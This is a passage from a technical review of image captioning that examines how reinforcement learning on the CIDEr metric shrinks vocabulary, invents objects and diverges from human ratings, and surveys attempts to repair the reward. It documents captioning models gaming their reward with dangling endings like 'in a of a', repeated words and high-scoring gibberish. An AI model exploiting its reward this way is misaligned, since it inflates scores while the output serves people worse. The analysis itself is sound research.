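Retraining roughly doubled the number of distinct words each of the three captioners used and raised R@1 by about four points. The frozen layers must therefore have kept enough information about the images to support the rarer words that CIDEr training had stopped the captioners from using.

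Honda and colleagues put the cross-entropy baseline through the second stage too, but with the weight on the CIDEr reward set to zero, so it had further cross-entropy training where the other captioners had SCST. They also switched off scheduled sampling, which feeds a captioner some of its own words during training, and chose the learning rate that gave the best R@1 on validation images. This makes the comparison a fair test of what the second stage contributes, and if anything it favors cross-entropy.

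By that test, CIDEr training lowered R@1 by 2.7 points for Att2in and 0.7 for Up-Down, and did not lower it for the Transformer. The common complaint that CIDEr training makes captions less distinctive is clearly true only for Att2in, the weakest of the three. In another comparison, which used a different image encoder, a CIDEr-trained Transformer had an R@1 of 27.1 with 691 distinct words, and a cross-entropy version had 26.2 with 1,174. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct words by two-fifths, but the captions remained about as easy to match to their images.

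CIDEr training seems to narrow the vocabulary but improve how well the captioner identifies what is in the picture, as the higher SPICE scores for objects and counting in Up-Down suggested. These two effects can cancel out. Retraining the output layer removes much of the narrowing and keeps the improvement, which would explain why the retrained Transformer beats both the others. But part of the gap could come from the baseline overfitting during its much longer cross-entropy training.

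### Weighting the rare words

In a second variant, Honda and colleagues made the retraining concentrate on the words that CIDEr training had suppressed. They kept a frozen copy of the CIDEr-trained captioner and multiplied its probability for each word by that of the version in training:

$$p(w) \propto p_\theta(w)\,p_{\text{frozen}}(w).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this combined probability for the word the human wrote. Suppose both copies initially give "parked" a probability of 0.9 and "docked" 0.1. The products are 0.81 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.988 and 0.012. The loss is then 4.4 if the human wrote "docked" and 0.01 if the human wrote "parked", compared with 2.3 and 0.11 under ordinary cross-entropy. The captioner therefore learns mostly from words to which it had given low probability.

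When the Transformer generated captions without the frozen copy, it used 1,776 distinct words and reached an R@1 of 32.5, but CIDEr fell to 103.1. With the frozen copy, it used 1,964 distinct words and reached an R@1 of 33.5 and a CIDEr of 107.3.

CIDEr fell by 24.6 points for the version without the frozen copy, but people rated its captions about as correct and fluent as the original's, and more distinctive. Five workers each compared the two captioners' output on 50 test images. For distinctiveness, a 3 meant that a caption gave the same information as the original's, and a higher score meant that it gave more of what was characteristic of the image. This version averaged 3.34, a statistically significant difference. On separate five-point scales, it scored 4.45 for correctness and 4.84 for fluency, against 4.42 and 4.83 for the original. Fifty images are too few to rule out a small loss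 of accuracy, but a loss in proportion to the fall in CIDEr would have shown.

The captioners' scores differ because of what the references happen to contain. For a photograph of a dog, the original captioner wrote "a dog laying on top of a couch", which scored 133.3. The retrained one wrote "a dog curled up asleep on a cushion", which scored 38.7. Both captions describe the photograph, but none of the five references contains any of the words the retrained captioner had regained. In another case, "a person flying a kite in the ocean" scored 60.2 and "a man kiteboarding on top of a body of water" scored 3.5.

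Over the whole test set, the number of caption words that appear in none of the image's references rose from 7,824 to 11,930. The cross-entropy baseline had almost as many, 10,661, but they were much more common words. Ranked by frequency in the training captions, its unmatched words were on average about 166th, those of the retrained captioner 380th, and those of human captions 816th. An unmatched common word is more likely to be a mistake, because a common word that fitted the image would probably appear in one of the five references. CIDEr gives no credit for unmatched words, whether they are common or rare.

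However, rarer words are not always more specific. The retrained captioner sometimes wrote "person" for "man", "animal" for "sheep" and "furniture" for "couch", because the general terms are less common in COCO captions than the specific ones. A larger vocabulary is also not enough unless the captioner learns which images the rare words fit. Sampling from the most probable words that together cover 95% of the probability raised the CIDEr-trained Transformer's vocabulary from 753 to 1,053 distinct words, but R@1 rose only from 26.6 to 26.9.

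### Stronger captioners trained on CIDEr

With both models trained on CIDEr, the Transformer's R@1 was 10.3 points higher than Att2in's, more than twice the gain from retraining the output layer of any captioner in the table. The Transformer used 69% more distinct words than Att2in, while retraining roughly doubled the number. Honda and colleagues also tested the pretrained captioner VinVL after CIDEr training. It used 1,126 distinct words, and its R@1 of 36.1 was higher than that of any version of their Transformer. Retraining its output layer raised R@1 by another 3.1 points and lowered CIDEr by 14.9 points.

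A consensus reward therefore does not fix how distinctive captions are. A captioner that recognizes more of an image can name more of the things most people would mention, and those alone are often enough to distinguish one image from another. This fits the CIDEr formula, which mainly discourages details that few writers would choose. The retraining results suggest that even VinVL still left out some of these details that it could have included.

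### Separating the reward from the optimizer

Honda and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning itself causes the loss of words. Their test alone cannot establish this, because retraining on human captions removes both SCST and CIDEr. The rare words could return because the captioner no longer learns from its own samples, or because it is no longer scored by a formula that penalizes unmatched words.

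Their CIDEr scores count against blaming the optimizer alone. If SCST had merely failed to find good rare words, supplying those words should have raised the reward or left it unchanged, but it fell in every captioner. If SCST had sampled the caption about the kiteboarder, it would have made that caption less likely. Att2in comes closest to an exception. Its vocabulary doubled while its score fell by only 2.0 points, so many of its missing words would have barely lowered the reward, and SCST had still not found them.

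Shi and colleagues changed the two factors separately. Their alternative reward, max-CIDEr, scores a caption by its similarity to the closest reference:

$$\text{max-CIDEr}(c) = \max_j \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\cos\big(\mathbf{g}^n(c), \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\big).$$

CIDEr pushes every caption toward the average of the references, whereas a caption can score well on max-CIDEr by resembling any one of them. The accompanying change to the optimizer keeps the reward the same but takes some training samples from a frozen copy of the captioner, saved before reinforcement learning, when its captions were still varied. The method multiplies each update from these samples by the ratio of the current captioner's probability for the caption to the frozen copy's, which keeps the gradient correct on average. For example, if a caption is a tenth as likely under the current captioner as under the frozen copy,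 its update is multiplied by a tenth.

They applied this to Up-Down. In the combined version, each training image had a one in ten chance of having both changes applied, and otherwise the model trained on it as usual. The CIDEr scores are averages over sampled captions.

| Training | CIDEr | Self-CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 111.9 | 0.160 |
| Changed reward only | 111.4 | 0.207 |
| Changed sampling only | 107.2 | 0.306 |
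| Both changes | 89.9 | 0.693 |
| Human captions | 84.5 | 0.888 |

Changing the sampling alone raised diversity about three times as much as changing the reward alone. Changing both raised it by 0.533, far more than the 0.193 that the separate gains add up to, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of the problem to each factor. A reward that allows variety has little effect while the captioner samples only its most probable captions, and even with varied samples, training on CIDEr still moves the captions toward the same average.

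The combined result may come partly from max-CIDEr rewarding many of the frozen copy's captions just for being plausible, since the similarity to the closest reference is always at least as high as the average similarity. Training would then partly teach the captioner to imitate its earlier version, much as keeping some cross-entropy loss does. Shi and colleagues ruled out one trivial explanation, that their captioner had just moved less far from its starting point, by showing that stopping ordinary training early gave a worse combination of accuracy and diversity. But the cross-entropy captioner that Luo and Shakhnarovich sampled at a temperature of 0.5 scored slightly better on both measures (94.1 and 0.717) without reinforcement learning. The comparison is loose, because the networks and possibly the number of samples differ, but it suggests that the method mostly preserves variety the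 captioner already had.

Honda and colleagues evaluated a captioner that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to match the image instead of the reference captions. Its captions were far more distinctive than those of the CIDEr-trained version, with an R@1 of 44.2 against 27.1, but it used only 952 distinct words, compared with 1,174 for the cross-entropy version. Its captions were also longer, at 13.0 words against 9.5, which gives them more room for detail. The reward probably largely determines how informative a caption is about its image, while the optimizer causes much of the vocabulary loss whatever the reward.

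### Loss of variety in newer captioners

If the optimizer makes output less varied under any reward, the same should happen in vision-language models now trained with rewards other than CIDEr. Two studies report signs of this, both using indirect measures.

*Clarification as Supervision* (2025) trains a captioner to describe images for a separate model that solves problems about them. It tracks the share of training batches in which all sampled captions earn the same reward, as an indicator of collapsing diversity. That share rose during training to about 0.42 when the reward depended only on success or failure, and to about 0.31 when an intermediate reward of 0.7 was added. The rise is consistent with a loss of variety, but different captions can also all succeed, and this becomes more common as the captioner improves. The gap between the two versions is even weaker evidence about variety,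 because equally varied captions are less likely to tie with three possible rewards than with two.

Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Re3Cap*, sampled many captions per image and recorded the best BLEU-4 score among them. They used GRPO to train a model with a reward based on how similar the images retrieved by its caption were to the original image. With one sample, the trained model scored higher than the starting model. As the number of samples grew, its best score rose more slowly than the starting model's and was eventually overtaken. This suggests that training had concentrated probability on captions the model could already write and made others less likely. Liang, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, credits sampling captions in groups with improving diversity, but it did not prevent the narrowing in *Re3Cap*.

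## Human ratings and counts of invented objects

Human judgments are the most direct way to check whether higher CIDEr scores go with better captions. Vedantam and colleagues collected such judgments when they introduced CIDEr, before anyone had trained a captioner on it. Their result is the main reason to trust the score, but it addresses a narrower question than whether a caption is good.

### The original validation

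Workers on Mechanical Turk read a reference caption and two candidate captions, without seeing the image, and decided which candidate was more similar to the reference. Three workers compared each pair of candidates against every reference. The candidate that won most of these comparisons counted as the human choice, and CIDEr matched that choice if it gave the same candidate the higher score.

CIDEr scores matched human judgments on 84% of 4,000 caption pairs when each image had 48 reference captions. The pairs were split equally among four kinds, some much easier than others. *SPICE* (2016), which introduced the SPICE score, repeated the test with five references per image, the usual number on COCO.

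| Candidates | Agreement, 48 references | Agreement, 5 references |
|---|---|---|
| Two human captions of the image | 71.8% | 61.9% |
| Human captions of the right and the wrong image | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| One human and one machine caption | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Two machine captions | 72.2% | 64.6% |
| All pairs | 84% | 78.9% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CIDEr almost always gives a lower score to a caption written for a different photograph, which raises the average. But SCST compares a sampled caption with the greedy caption from the same model, usually with five references. The closest comparison in the table is between two machine captions, where CIDEr is right 64.6% of the time, and two captions from one model are probably even harder to tell apart. Such a noisy signal can still be useful because random errors, unlike consistent ones, cancel over many thousands of comparisons.

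The machine captions came from five systems that predate neural captioning. One of them, Babytalk, built sentences from the output of object detectors, while another retrieved existing sentences. CIDEr and people ranked the five almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. But none of the systems had been trained to maximize CIDEr, so the test didn't include the kind of captions that such training produces.

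CIDEr's 84% also concerns resemblance to what people write, which Vedantam and colleagues distinguished from what people like. They compared that figure with older metrics' accuracy at predicting which of two captions workers called the better description of an image, which was 79.5% for METEOR. The comparison therefore does not show how well CIDEr predicts preferences.

CIDEr had a correlation of 0.58 with human quality ratings on Flickr8k, slightly above METEOR's 0.56. People wrote all the captions in that test, and a retrieval system matched them to images. The ratings therefore mostly reflect whether a well-formed sentence fits the picture, which is what CIDEr measures best.

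### The 2015 COCO challenge

Chen and colleagues hoped to add human evaluations to the COCO server every year. For the 2015 captioning challenge, workers made 255,000 judgments of captions from 15 competing systems, human captions and random captions. *SPICE* compares these judgments with automatic scores, excluding the random captions.

Across the 16 remaining entries, CIDEr scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of correctness. Their correlation with ratings of detail was −0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few entries. Their correlation with overall quality, measured by how often people judged a caption at least as good as a human one, was 0.43, compared with 0.88 for SPICE. CIDEr ranked the human captions seventh, which may account for much of the low correlation, since human captions are one of only 16 data points.

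These systems entered the challenge more than a year before SCST appeared, so CIDEr was insensitive to detail even before captioners were optimized for it.

### Ratings of captioners trained on CIDEr

Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues (2018), an IBM group that included two of SCST's inventors, tested whether people preferred captions from a captioner trained on CIDEr. In *Adversarial Semantic Alignment for Improved Image Captions*, they trained the same captioner with cross-entropy, with CIDEr, and with CIDEr plus a reward from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell matching human captions from generated or mismatched ones. Five workers per image rated the captions and picked the best. The captioner with the combined reward beat both others by majority vote, although it had a lower CIDEr score (115.1) than the captioner trained on CIDEr alone (118.9).

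Dognin and colleagues also used a separately trained model to score how well each caption matched its image. CIDEr training raised the average CIDEr score over four random seeds from 101.6 to 116.1, but the average matching score was almost unchanged, going from 0.186 to 0.184.

*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) reports ratings of COCO captions for 500 images from the Karpathy test set. Four of the researchers rated one human caption and four machine captions for each image, without knowing where each caption came from, and a second rater checked every score. They scored precision and recall from 1 to 5. Precision measures whether what the caption states is true, and recall measures how much of the image's important content it covers. The overall score is the average of the two, minus penalties for faults such as bad grammar.

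| Captions | Precision | Recall | Overall | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 |
| VinVL, large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 |
| VinVL, base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 |

CIDEr and the human raters rank the four captioning models in the same order. The large VinVL scores 31 CIDEr points higher than Up-Down, and its overall human rating is 0.37 higher. Human-written captions are rated another 0.31 above the large VinVL's, but their CIDEr score is 30 points lower. Human captions ranked about 250th on the public leaderboard, which orders systems by CIDEr.

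One photograph shows water from a broken hydrant forming a rainbow. The machine caption "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street" is accurate but leaves out the rainbow, so it got 5 for precision and 3 for recall, with a CIDEr score of 205.2. The human caption mentions the rainbow and calls the hydrant "busted". It got 5 on both scales but a CIDEr score of only 120.5, as expected from a formula that gives lower scores to captions with details few other writers mention.

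The raters had also written the scoring rules, which give coverage and accuracy equal weight. But human captions scored highest on precision too, so the result does not depend entirely on the weight given to coverage. The raters may sometimes have recognized human captions by their unusual wording, even though the sources were hidden.

The large VinVL's CIDEr score of 141.8 is close to the 140.9 published for it after CIDEr training and well above the 130.8 under cross-entropy, so Kasai and colleagues almost certainly rated the CIDEr-trained version. Its captions were fluent. A caption lost at least half a point for a broken sentence, and the average fluency penalty was 0.005, so at most five of 500 captions were broken. Dangling endings therefore do not explain why its ratings were lower than people's.

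The study does not compare a captioner before and after CIDEr training, and the four systems differ in size, data and architecture, so CIDEr training may explain little of why the newer ones were rated better. There is more direct evidence that large differences in CIDEr can matter little to readers. Honda and colleagues lowered one captioner's score by 24.6 points without lowering its human ratings for correctness. Guo and colleagues' volunteers tended to prefer captions from a filtered captioner, although it scored lower on CIDEr than ordinary SCST.

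### Objects that are not in the picture

Human raters are slow and may disagree about style, but it is usually easy to check whether a photograph contains a bench. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) used facts of this kind to define CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). In this field, hallucination means mentioning something that is not in the image.

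CHAIR covers the 80 object categories that COCO's annotators had marked in the images. A program looks up each word of a caption in a list of synonyms, so that "player", for example, counts as a person. An object counts as present if the annotators marked it or if any reference caption mentions it. Both sources are necessary, because people leave many objects out of their captions, while the annotations cover "dining table" but not the coffee tables and side tables that people also call tables. The measure has two forms:

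$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

Rohrbach and colleagues compared cross-entropy and SCST versions of five captioners on the Karpathy test images, using beam search. LRCN is an older captioner without attention.

| Captioner | CIDEr: cross-entropy | CIDEr: SCST | CHAIR$_s$: cross-entropy | CHAIR$_s$: SCST |
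|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2in | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Up-Down without detector | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Up-Down | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five captioners after SCST training. The share of captions with an invented object rose for the three captioners with attention, most for Up-Down without its detector, by 5.2 percentage points, or about 260 captions in 5,000. It fell by one point for FC, a change small enough to be chance. Each comparison uses one training run per version, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. The increase for Att2in also depends on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, its SCST version invented objects in 10.8% of captions, the same rate as its cross-entropy version with beam search.

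Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr does not penalize invented objects enough. In one of their examples, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scored 87, although the image showed no bench. "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 54. The wrong noun lowers the score, but the caption can gain more than it loses by matching other words and coming closer to the references in length.

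By the earlier calculation, a word is worth including once it has a 16% chance of being correct. A captioner that named objects at that threshold would be wrong about five times in six. But CIDEr training also seems to improve object recognition, so the number of invented objects can rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

CHAIR measures something that CIDEr misses. In the same study, workers rated captions from five models on 500 images, and CIDEr's correlation with their ratings was 0.282. Adding a CHAIR term that rewards the absence of invented objects raised the correlation to 0.321. The gain is small, and even the combined score predicts the rating of an individual caption poorly.

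Pretrained models still made such mistakes. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested them on COCO and on part of NoCaps, a dataset with many kinds of object that COCO captions do not cover. On COCO, CIDEr training changed CHAIR$_s$ only slightly. It rose from 10.0% to 10.9% for base VinVL and from 10.5% to 10.6% for large VinVL, and fell from 8.9% to 8.1% for large OFA.

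The results were different on the unfamiliar images in NoCaps. CIDEr training raised the base VinVL's rate of invented objects there from 21.2% to 32.1%, while its CIDEr score also rose, from 83.1 to 87.5. For OFA, the rate rose from 10.2% to 12.4% and CIDEr from 103.2 to 113.1. For a photograph of a green bin with an orange face on it, VinVL's caption mentioned a painted face before CIDEr training and "a picture of a dog" afterwards. Dai and colleagues think SCST leads captioners to include riskier details. Guesses that are right on COCO may be wrong more often when the objects are unfamiliar.

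Researchers still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed image descriptions of up to 512 tokens, written by vision-language models. Long descriptions have many more chances to include an invented object, so their CHAIR$_s$ is not comparable with the figures for ten-word captions. Neither form of CHAIR counts wrong colours or actions, or anything outside the listed categories.

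### Human preferences for long descriptions

*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of captioning metrics with human preferences. It contains 6,522 judgments, collected between October 2024 and February 2025, of detailed descriptions by 14 vision-language models and by people. The judges, all graduate students in language processing, saw an image with two anonymous descriptions and chose the better one or called a tie. They were instructed to consider accuracy and coverage of important content, and to penalize invented objects strictly.

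CIDEr agreed with 38.4% of these judgments, which is poor even with three possible verdicts. METEOR agreed with 57.6%, a rule of always choosing the longer description with 58.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as a judge, with 62.8%. Two human judges agreed with each other 68.3% of the time. When Cheng and colleagues ranked whole models by each measure, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.930, and CIDEr's at −0.279. CIDEr's ranking was of no use, but with so few models, the negative correlation does not show that CIDEr tends to give worse models higher scores.

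Developers no longer train models of this generation on CIDEr, so overfitting to it cannot explain this result. The task has moved outside the range the score was built for. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) had already found that CIDEr-D works badly when captions are much longer than COCO's, vary widely in length, or have few references. Under CIDEr-D's length penalty, a caption 10% longer than its reference keeps 99% of its similarity score if the reference has 10 words, but only 0.4% if it has 200.

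In *CapArena*, GPT-4o's descriptions matched or beat the human ones, in part because even careful writers overlooked details. The gap that Kasai and colleagues measured in 2021 between human and machine captions has closed, at least for this kind of description.

### Why a validated score can fail as a reward

Training a captioning model on a score changes the captions it produces, so a score that agreed with human judgment on earlier captions may not agree with it on the new ones.

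In the mildest case, a caption's score is its quality plus an unrelated random error. If quality and error have equal variance, the score's correlation with quality is 0.71, which would be excellent for a captioning metric. A caption that scores 4 points above average is then on average 2 points better in quality, and error accounts for the other 2 points. Selecting captions by score therefore improves quality by half as much as the score suggests.

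Dangling endings are worse because the error is systematic. Suppose one ordinary caption in 10,000 ends in "with a" and CIDEr misjudges every one. A validation test with 4,000 pairs contains 8,000 captions, so it would include about one such caption, and misjudging it would lower the measured agreement by 0.025 percentage points. SCST can then make these endings common, as it did in about half of the captions in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The 84% agreement measured on ordinary captions did not reveal this problem.

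Optimization can also separate things that normally occur together. In human captions, "with a" is a fair sign that a detail follows, but a captioner can earn credit for the phrase without supplying the detail. Dos Santos and colleagues found a similar effect with length. Captioners trained on CIDEr-D matched the length of their references partly by repeating the same word several times.

A score learned from human ratings can fail in the same way. Seo, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, used about 130,000 captions, each judged by ten people, to train a network to predict ratings. When they used its predictions as the reward, the network gave high ratings to "severely ill-formed captions", a kind it had not been trained to rate. They got better results by giving every unrated caption a reward equal to the baseline, so that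 only captions people had rated affected training.

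## Repairing the text-based reward

Human ratings are too slow to collect during training, so most attempts to repair the reward kept the reference captions and changed how a generated caption is compared with them. Researchers combined CIDEr with a second score, trained the captioning model on human captions as well as the reward, or changed CIDEr's penalties. Most of these repairs reduced the fault they were meant to fix but introduced another.

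### Training on SPICE alone

SPICE looked like a promising replacement for CIDEr because it had matched human judgments of overall quality much better in the 2015 COCO challenge. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) used SPICE as a reward. Its method estimates the value of each word by completing the sentence several times from that point and averaging the scores, whereas SCST gives every word the score of the whole caption.

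The resulting captions were detailed but full of repeated phrases. The caption for a photograph of a fire engine described a bus "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". Liu and colleagues print four SPICE-trained captions. All four are exactly 30 words long, the length at which their program cuts captions off, and three end mid-phrase, apparently because the captioner had not learned to stop.

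The formula for SPICE explains why. If the caption has $c$ items, such as "bus", "red bus" and "bus on street", the pooled references have $r$, and $m$ of them match, the score is

$$F = \frac{2m}{c+r}.$$

Adding an item to a caption raises its expected SPICE score $F$ whenever the item's probability $q$ of matching is greater than $F/2$. Scores on COCO are around 0.2, so an item is worth adding if it has more than about a 10% chance of matching. A matching item earns full credit even if only one of the five writers mentioned it, whereas CIDEr often discourages such details. Li, Chen and Liu (2019), in *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*, point out that SPICE does not penalize duplicates either. It also has no term for length or grammar. Estimating the value of each word separately did not prevent the repetition, which suggests that the fault was in the reward and not in how SCST spreads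 credit over a caption.

### SPIDEr and its human ratings

Liu and colleagues proposed two criteria for a captioning metric: captions that people consider good should score high, and people should consider high-scoring captions good. SPICE met the first criterion but not the second, which is hard to test until someone trains a captioner on the metric.

Liu and colleagues' solution was SPIDEr, which weights SPICE and CIDEr equally. They included CIDEr to reward fluency, which SPICE does not measure. They argue that SPIDEr meets the first criterion because both of its parts do. It is doubtful that CIDEr does, since it often scores good human captions below plain machine ones.

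SPIDEr, the average of SPICE and CIDEr-D, also gives CIDEr-D more influence despite the equal weights, because CIDEr-D has a larger range. *aac metrics*, a software library for scoring captions, lists a range of 0 to 1 for SPICE and 0 to 5.5 for SPIDEr. After CIDEr training, Up-Down has a CIDEr of 1.20 and a SPICE of 0.21 before multiplying by 100, so CIDEr makes up 85% of their sum.

On the COCO server, the captioner's CIDEr score was 94.7 after cross-entropy training, 99.5 after training on CIDEr and 100.0 after training on SPIDEr. Training on a mix of BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr gave the highest score, 101.3.

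Liu and colleagues then had three people rate each caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority decided. The raters judged 38% of the cross-entropy captions better than bad, compared with 87% of human captions in a separate sample. The SPIDEr captioner beat the one trained on the mixed reward by 4 percentage points, despite lower scores on the COCO metrics. Both beat cross-entropy, and all three differences were statistically significant. *ACES* (2024), a study of audio captioning metrics, reports SPIDEr's gain over cross-entropy as 10.56%. If that means percentage points, about 49% of the SPIDEr captions were better than bad, still far below the human figure.

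The raters did not see captions from a captioner trained on CIDEr alone, so the study does not show that adding SPICE to CIDEr helped. The definitions of the four ratings also cover only content (whether the caption is correct, specific and complete), so a rater following them closely would have had little reason to mark down a stray "with a".

*Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017) also supplements CIDEr, using a second model that estimates whether a caption follows logically from a reference. If the estimate is below 0.33, the method subtracts a fixed amount from the reward, roughly the score of the cross-entropy captioner. On one video dataset this amount was 0.45, so a caption that scored 0.60 but contradicted the reference would earn 0.15. The penalty catches a single wrong word that would barely lower the CIDEr score. But a true detail that the reference leaves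 out does not follow from the reference either, so the penalty could make captioners even less likely to include unusual details.

### Keeping human captions in the objective

Li and colleagues found that their CIDEr-trained captioner tended to end captions with a preposition and "a". One of its captions, "a little girl holding a cat in a of a", scored 148, while the human caption "girl with a yellow shirt holding a small cat" scored 139. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) repeats the example to illustrate reward hacking.

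Li and colleagues first added SPICE to the reward, expecting it to penalize the bad endings as unmatched relations. This raised SPICE from 21.0 to 21.3 and lowered CIDEr from 120.9 to 120.4, but a captioner trained on the combined reward still wrote "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a". They concluded that a perfect metric would be hard to design and that training also needed direct supervision from human captions.

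Wang and Chan had restored some diversity by adding cross-entropy to the reward. Li and colleagues used a contrastive loss instead. It compares the captioner's probability $p$ for a caption with the probability $p_b$ from a frozen copy trained on cross-entropy. For the image's own human caption $S^+$ and a caption $S^-$ of some other image, the loss simplifies to

$$L_1 = -\log\frac{p(S^+)}{p(S^+)+p_b(S^+)} - \log\frac{p_b(S^-)}{p(S^-)+p_b(S^-)}.$$

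The loss starts at 1.39, when the captioner and its frozen copy assign the same probabilities. It falls to 0.81 if the captioner doubles the probability of the right caption and halves that of the wrong one. The captioner learns to prefer captions that fit the given image and not others. Ordinary cross-entropy encourages this only indirectly.

Li and colleagues argue that simply adding the two losses pulls the network in a direction that suits neither. They turned to meta-learning, a family of methods that look for weights from which a network can adapt quickly to several tasks. If $L_2$ is the loss for the CIDEr and SPICE reward, the method first takes a trial step for each loss separately, and then updates the original weights with the gradients found at the two trial points:

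$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_i(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\big(\lambda\nabla L_1(\theta_1') + \nabla L_2(\theta_2')\big).$$

With $\lambda$ set to 0.1, the reward keeps most of the weight. The table compares this method with three simpler ones, using R@1 to measure distinctiveness.

| Training | CIDEr | SPICE | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss only | 110.2 | 20.3 | 55.6 |
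| Reward only | 120.4 | 21.3 | 38.9 |
| Sum of the two losses | 119.3 | 21.2 | 42.6 |
| Meta-learning | 121.0 | 21.7 | 56.9 |

Meta-learning kept the high CIDEr score and recovered all of the lost R@1. But the R@1 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues ranked the images by the captioner's own probabilities. The contrastive loss trains those probabilities to separate right images from wrong ones, so the test is close to scoring the model on its own training objective. Honda and colleagues used a separate retrieval model.

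It is also unclear why the trial steps should help so much. The final update is still a weighted sum of two gradients, each measured slightly ahead of the current weights. For a quadratic loss with curvature $k$, this only multiplies the gradient by $1-\alpha k$. With the paper's $\alpha$ of 0.01 and a curvature of 10, that factor is 0.9. A real network's loss is more complicated, but the method cannot remove a conflict between the two objectives.

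Li and colleagues show the effect of meta-learning on bad endings only through examples. For an image of a bathroom, training on the sum of losses produced "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a", with a combined CIDEr and SPICE score of 1.87. Meta-learning added the missing word "shower" and scored 2.46. All five references mention the shower, so the complete caption was better under the reward too. Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to find it, so the bad ending in this case was due to the optimizer as well as the score.

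For another photograph, the captioner trained only on the reward wrote "a horse drawn carriage on a street", which scored 3.25. The meta-learning captioner wrote "two horses pulling a carriage in front of a building", which scored 1.15, although Li and colleagues consider it accurate. The pair of horses and the building each appear in only one of the five references, so the reward still discouraged both details.

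### CIDEr-R and longer captions

Dos Santos and colleagues worked with #PraCegoVer, a dataset of Instagram photographs with Portuguese descriptions written for people with visual impairments. Each photograph has only one reference. The references average 37.8 words with a standard deviation of 26.8, while those in COCO average 10.5 words and vary little in length. Training on CIDEr-D with #PraCegoVer produced repetitive captions. One, for an aerial photograph, uses "casas" ("houses") six times in 20 words.

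CIDEr-D's length penalty is no more lenient for long references than for short ones, so a captioner that runs out of things to say gains by repeating itself. Dos Santos and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the length of the reference and added a second penalty for repetition. Their score, CIDEr-R, replaces the length factor in CIDEr-D with

$$P_R^{0.8}\,P_L^{0.2}, \qquad P_L = e^{-(l(c)-l(s))^2/l(s)^2}, \qquad P_R = \prod_{w \in c} f(w)^{1/l(c)}.$$

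The product runs over the distinct words in the caption. For a word that also occurs in the reference, $f(w) = 1/(1 + d)$, where $d$ is the difference between its counts in the caption and the reference. For any other word, $f(w)$ is 1 divided by its count in the caption. A word used three times in the caption and once in the reference gets a factor of 1/3.

By this formula, the caption with six "casas" still keeps about 84% of its similarity, so the repetition penalty is mild. The looser length penalty matters more. The reference for that photograph has 23 words, so padding a caption from 10 words to 20 raises the length factor from 0.10 to 0.88 in CIDEr-D, but only from 0.94 to just under 1 in CIDEr-R. In CIDEr-R, the gain from padding no longer makes up for the repetition penalty.

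Dos Santos and colleagues trained AoANet three times with each reward on each dataset. SPICE has no parser for Portuguese, so the last two rows have no SPICE scores.

| Data | CIDEr-D: trained on CIDEr-D | CIDEr-D: trained on CIDEr-R | SPICE: trained on CIDEr-D | SPICE: trained on CIDEr-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 120.5 | 116.2 | 21.1 | 20.3 |
| COCO subset, one reference | 97.9 | 93.5 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
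| Flickr30k | 45.3 | 44.2 | 12.2 | 11.9 |
| #PraCegoVer, up to 20 words | 9.5 | 10.9 | – | – |
| #PraCegoVer, all lengths | 4.7 | 3.3 | – | – |

On ordinary COCO data, the new reward made both scores worse. It raised the SPICE score when each image had a single reference. On the shorter Portuguese descriptions, it gave a higher CIDEr-D score than training on CIDEr-D itself. On descriptions of all lengths, both captioners scored so low that neither can have matched the references well.

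The new fault is that captions are too short. Even a one-word caption keeps more than 80% of its similarity under the CIDEr-R penalties, so they do little to discourage omissions. For a photograph of a cat at a mirror, the CIDEr-D captioner wrote "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror", and the CIDEr-R captioner wrote "a cat sitting in front of a mirror". The second caption reads better but omits the cat's colours, a real loss for someone who cannot see the photograph. Dos Santos and colleagues did not have people rate the trained captioners' output.

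CIDEr-R can still score gibberish above a correct caption. In one hand-made test, a jumble that begins "A bird sitting on the on on on cat" scored 201.1 on CIDEr-D, while the correct "A cow standing next to a dog on dirt ground" scored 15.4. CIDEr-R narrowed the gap, giving the jumble 129.6 and the correct caption 89.1.

### Fluency errors in audio captioning

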